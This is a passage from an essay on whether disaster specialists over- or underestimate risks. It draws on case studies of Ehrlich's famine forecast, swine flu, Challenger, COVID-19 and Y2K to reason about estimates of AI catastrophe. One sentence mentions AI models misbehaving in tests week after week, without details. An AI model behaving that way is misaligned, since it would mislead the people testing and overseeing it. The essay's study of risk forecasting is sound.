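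If immersion made people more fearful each year, the most experienced experts should have given the highest estimates. Williams and colleagues found no significant relationship between years of experience and the forecast. This is some of the most direct evidence available on the question, but the survey would have missed people who had left the field. It would also have missed any change in the experts' first months, because they all had at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree.

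Another result gives slightly more support to the idea of distortion. Each expert chose one conflict to answer detailed questions about, and all of them estimated how likely each conflict was to be the cause if a nuclear catastrophe happened. Those who chose the Korean peninsula gave it a median 28% chance, compared with 20% among the other experts. The differences for the United States and China, and for Russia and NATO, were in the same direction but could easily be due to chance, and there was no difference for India and Pakistan. The Korean difference may exist because studying a conflict makes it look more dangerous, or because people study the conflict that already worries them most.

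The experts weren't more alarmed about everything. These are the median probabilities for four events by 2030:

| Event by 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental detonation of a nuclear weapon | 1% | 0.05% |
| Deliberate detonation, other than a test | 1% | 0.5% |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% |
| Another new state acquires nuclear weapons | 1% | 5% |

If the experts were fearful in general, they would also have given higher figures for new nuclear states. They may have learned from the many countries that could have built a bomb and didn't, but they had hardly any experience from which to judge how often weapons go off by accident.

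The experts who best predicted their colleagues' forecasts about events before 2030 generally gave higher probabilities of a nuclear catastrophe, whereas good predictors in the 2022 tournament had given lower ones.

### Famine and swine flu

Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine is a much clearer failure than the Lugar survey's forecast of an attack. In 1968 Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, opened *The Population Bomb* by saying that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed at most several million people in that decade. Ehrlich gave no probability, but if we read his confidence as 95%, someone who put the chance of his forecast coming true at 5% gave the actual outcome 19 times the probability he did.

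The book also contained three scenarios. Ehrlich called them possibilities, not predictions, but hundreds of millions of people starved in even the most optimistic one, and he challenged readers to think of a more optimistic one. New varieties of wheat were already raising harvests in India and Pakistan. Hirt and Markman's experiments suggest that writing out how plant breeding might succeed would have improved Ehrlich's judgment more than writing a fourth disaster scenario. His training may also have contributed to his error, since he was an expert on butterflies, not farming. But the agronomist William Paddock and his brother had published a similar forecast of famine the year before.

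The American swine flu programme of 1976 probably doesn't belong in lists of false alarms, where it often appears beside Ehrlich's predictions. Early that year, a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed more than half a million Americans. President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. The feared pandemic never came, and in December officials stopped the programme because some of the more than 40 million people vaccinated had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis.

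Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who investigated the affair for the government, found that the experts' private odds of a pandemic had ranged from roughly 2% to 20%. At those odds, the most likely outcome was no pandemic, so the fact that none occurred doesn't show that the estimates were too high. The bigger mistake was how officials used the estimates. The memory of 1918 made doing nothing look unforgivable, and nobody with the power to decide seems to have asked for a probability. Making the vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared somewhere else would have suited a 10% risk much better.

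A politician who hears "10%" from an AI safety researcher could make the same mistake. If the resulting policy turns out badly, people may blame the estimate.

### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission that investigated, described NASA's own risk estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. People at NASA had estimated the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the higher figures coming from working engineers and the lowest from managers. Feynman remarked that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

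*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. A run of 24 safe flights followed by a disaster is about 790 times as likely if the risk is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in 100,000. The ratio from a decade without a nuclear attack was only 1.4 to 1. A single disaster can discredit a very low estimate, while quiet years reduce a high one only slowly. If the disaster were human extinction, no one would be left to learn that a very low estimate had been wrong.

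The managers also had a usable base rate. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about one in 24. The managers' estimate implied that the shuttle's boosters were about 4,000 times more reliable than that. The boosters were better than most of those rockets, but not by nearly that much. Feynman thought the managers might have wanted to reassure the government so that it would keep paying, or might sincerely have believed their figure.

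The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) makes the sincere explanation more plausible. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the booster joints, which engineers had not expected. They analysed the damage, concluded that the joint had enough safety margin, and accepted the risk. As more shuttles returned with damaged rings, the damage began to seem normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

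In her account, it affected engineers as well as managers. Years of exposure to evidence of a possible disaster had made the people who worked on the joints calmer, and they repeatedly agreed that the joints were safe enough. Some finally objected on the eve of the launch because the weather was so cold.

Some of that calm was reasonable, since each safe return was evidence that a damaged ring could survive a flight, but the evidence was weak. Even if the true risk had been 11% per flight, there would have been about a 6% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. People who watch AI models misbehave in tests week after week, without serious consequences, are in a similar position. Their estimates of the danger could fall faster than the evidence justifies.

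### Early forecasts of COVID-19

NASA's managers had a reason to want a low figure. British scientists forecasting the COVID-19 pandemic had less at stake, and they were too low as well. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 experts and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. The forecasts were for the end of that year:

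| Forecast | Experts' median | Public's median | Best estimate of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.6 |

The public thought the disease was far deadlier than it was, but still underestimated the total number of deaths because they greatly underestimated how many people would catch it. People could make a similar mistake about AI if they can easily picture a killer robot but are slow to grasp how fast a technology can spread.

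The experts' estimates were more accurate than the public's on all four questions, but the experts were overconfident. Each expert gave a range meant to have a 75% chance of containing the number of British deaths, but only 36% of these ranges contained it, compared with 10% of the public's. The experts can only loosely be called disaster specialists, because 65 were statisticians and only 19 were epidemiologists.

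Modellers of infectious disease in the United States also predicted too few deaths, though McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, report that the outcome fell within the modellers' 90% ranges. Recchia and colleagues describe a comparison from early May 2020 between American experts and practised generalists on the forecasting site Metaculus. The experts' median forecast was 256,000 deaths by the end of the year, and the Metaculus median was 197,000. The final count was 379,705. The more worried specialists were closer in this comparison, but the Metaculus forecasters seem to have beaten specialists on several other questions about the pandemic.

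Disease forecasters made the opposite mistake during the Ebola outbreak of 2014. Four of the seven best-case forecasts published during the outbreak still predicted more deaths than occurred. If epidemiologists' training or temperament always pushed them towards alarm, their forecasts in 2020 should not have been too low.

### When prevention works

The Ebola forecasts may have been better than they look. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have as many as 1.4 million cases by the following January if nothing changed. The whole epidemic ended with fewer than 29,000 reported cases, but in the meantime governments and aid workers had sent much more help, and people had begun to bury the dead more safely.

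The Y2K bug presents the same difficulty. Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, and engineers feared that these programs would read 2000 as 1900 and fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Only scattered problems occurred when the date came, and many people decided that the experts had invented the danger.

Suppose the chance of serious disruption from the Y2K bug was 50% without repairs and 2% with them (these numbers are invented). An engineer who said "50% if we do nothing" would have been right. But after the repairs were made and little went wrong on 1 January 2000, they would have looked as foolish as someone who had made the figure up.

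One way to separate the two is to look at countries that did less. Italy, Russia and South Korea spent relatively little on repairs and still had few serious failures, which suggests that the danger was smaller than the most alarming warnings implied. The comparison is imperfect because those countries relied less on old software and could use fixes that others had paid for. The bug was certainly real. In Sheffield, England, a date error in a hospital computer gave about 150 pregnant women the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

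Engineers could also test the claim before the deadline by setting a spare computer's clock forward and watching what happened. Controlled tests of AI models are a partial equivalent, but only for dangers that today's models can show.

Any p(doom) that doesn't state what it assumes about prevention has this problem. If someone says 20% assuming that governments do nothing, and governments then act and no catastrophe follows, the estimate may still have been sound. But forecasters can't always use this as an excuse. Lugar asked his respondents what would happen, not what would happen without more spending, so they should have allowed for the success of the programmes they supported.

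### Which way the errors run

These cases are famous because a disaster, or the absence of a predicted one, drew attention. They aren't a random sample of disaster specialists' forecasts, so counting the overestimates and underestimates among them can't show which error is more common. A presidential commission investigated the *Challenger* accident, but no one holds an inquiry when a predicted dirty bomb attack doesn't happen. Expensive false alarms do get attention, but cheap ones and accurate forecasts are soon forgotten.

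Tetlock's forecasts come closer to a fair sample, because the questions were set before anyone knew the answers. In 1997 he asked the same 34 people about nuclear weapons and national borders. On average, both specialists and non-specialists overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread and underestimated how many borders would change. The direction of the error depended at least as much on the subject as on who was forecasting.

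With that caution, the direction of people's errors does seem to be related to their role. Those who run a hazardous operation tend to underestimate its danger, as NASA's managers and the industrial toxicologists did, while those who campaign against a danger tend to overestimate it, as Ehrlich did and as Lugar's respondents did when they forecast new nuclear states. The survey by Williams and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern. Experts affiliated with government gave lower estimates and those in advocacy organisations gave higher ones, but the groups were too small to rule out chance.

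Safety researchers at AI companies belong to both groups, since they help run the hazardous operation and also warn the public about it. The history gives no clear prediction for them. It tentatively suggests that campaigners for a pause will overestimate harm from AI and that product teams will underestimate it.

Feedback seems to affect how well calibrated people are more than whether they estimate too high or too low. Weather forecasters, who find out the next day whether it rained, are unusually well calibrated. But frequent feedback about ordinary days can mislead people about rare ones. The shuttle engineers saw 24 successes and no disasters, and their confidence grew. Someone who writes AI catastrophe scenarios has the opposite experience, with many imagined disasters and no real outcomes to compare them with. An AI engineer's daily experience is closer to that of the shuttle engineers.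 If such experience causes the errors, scenario writers and AI engineers could both become less accurate over time, and their estimates could move further apart.
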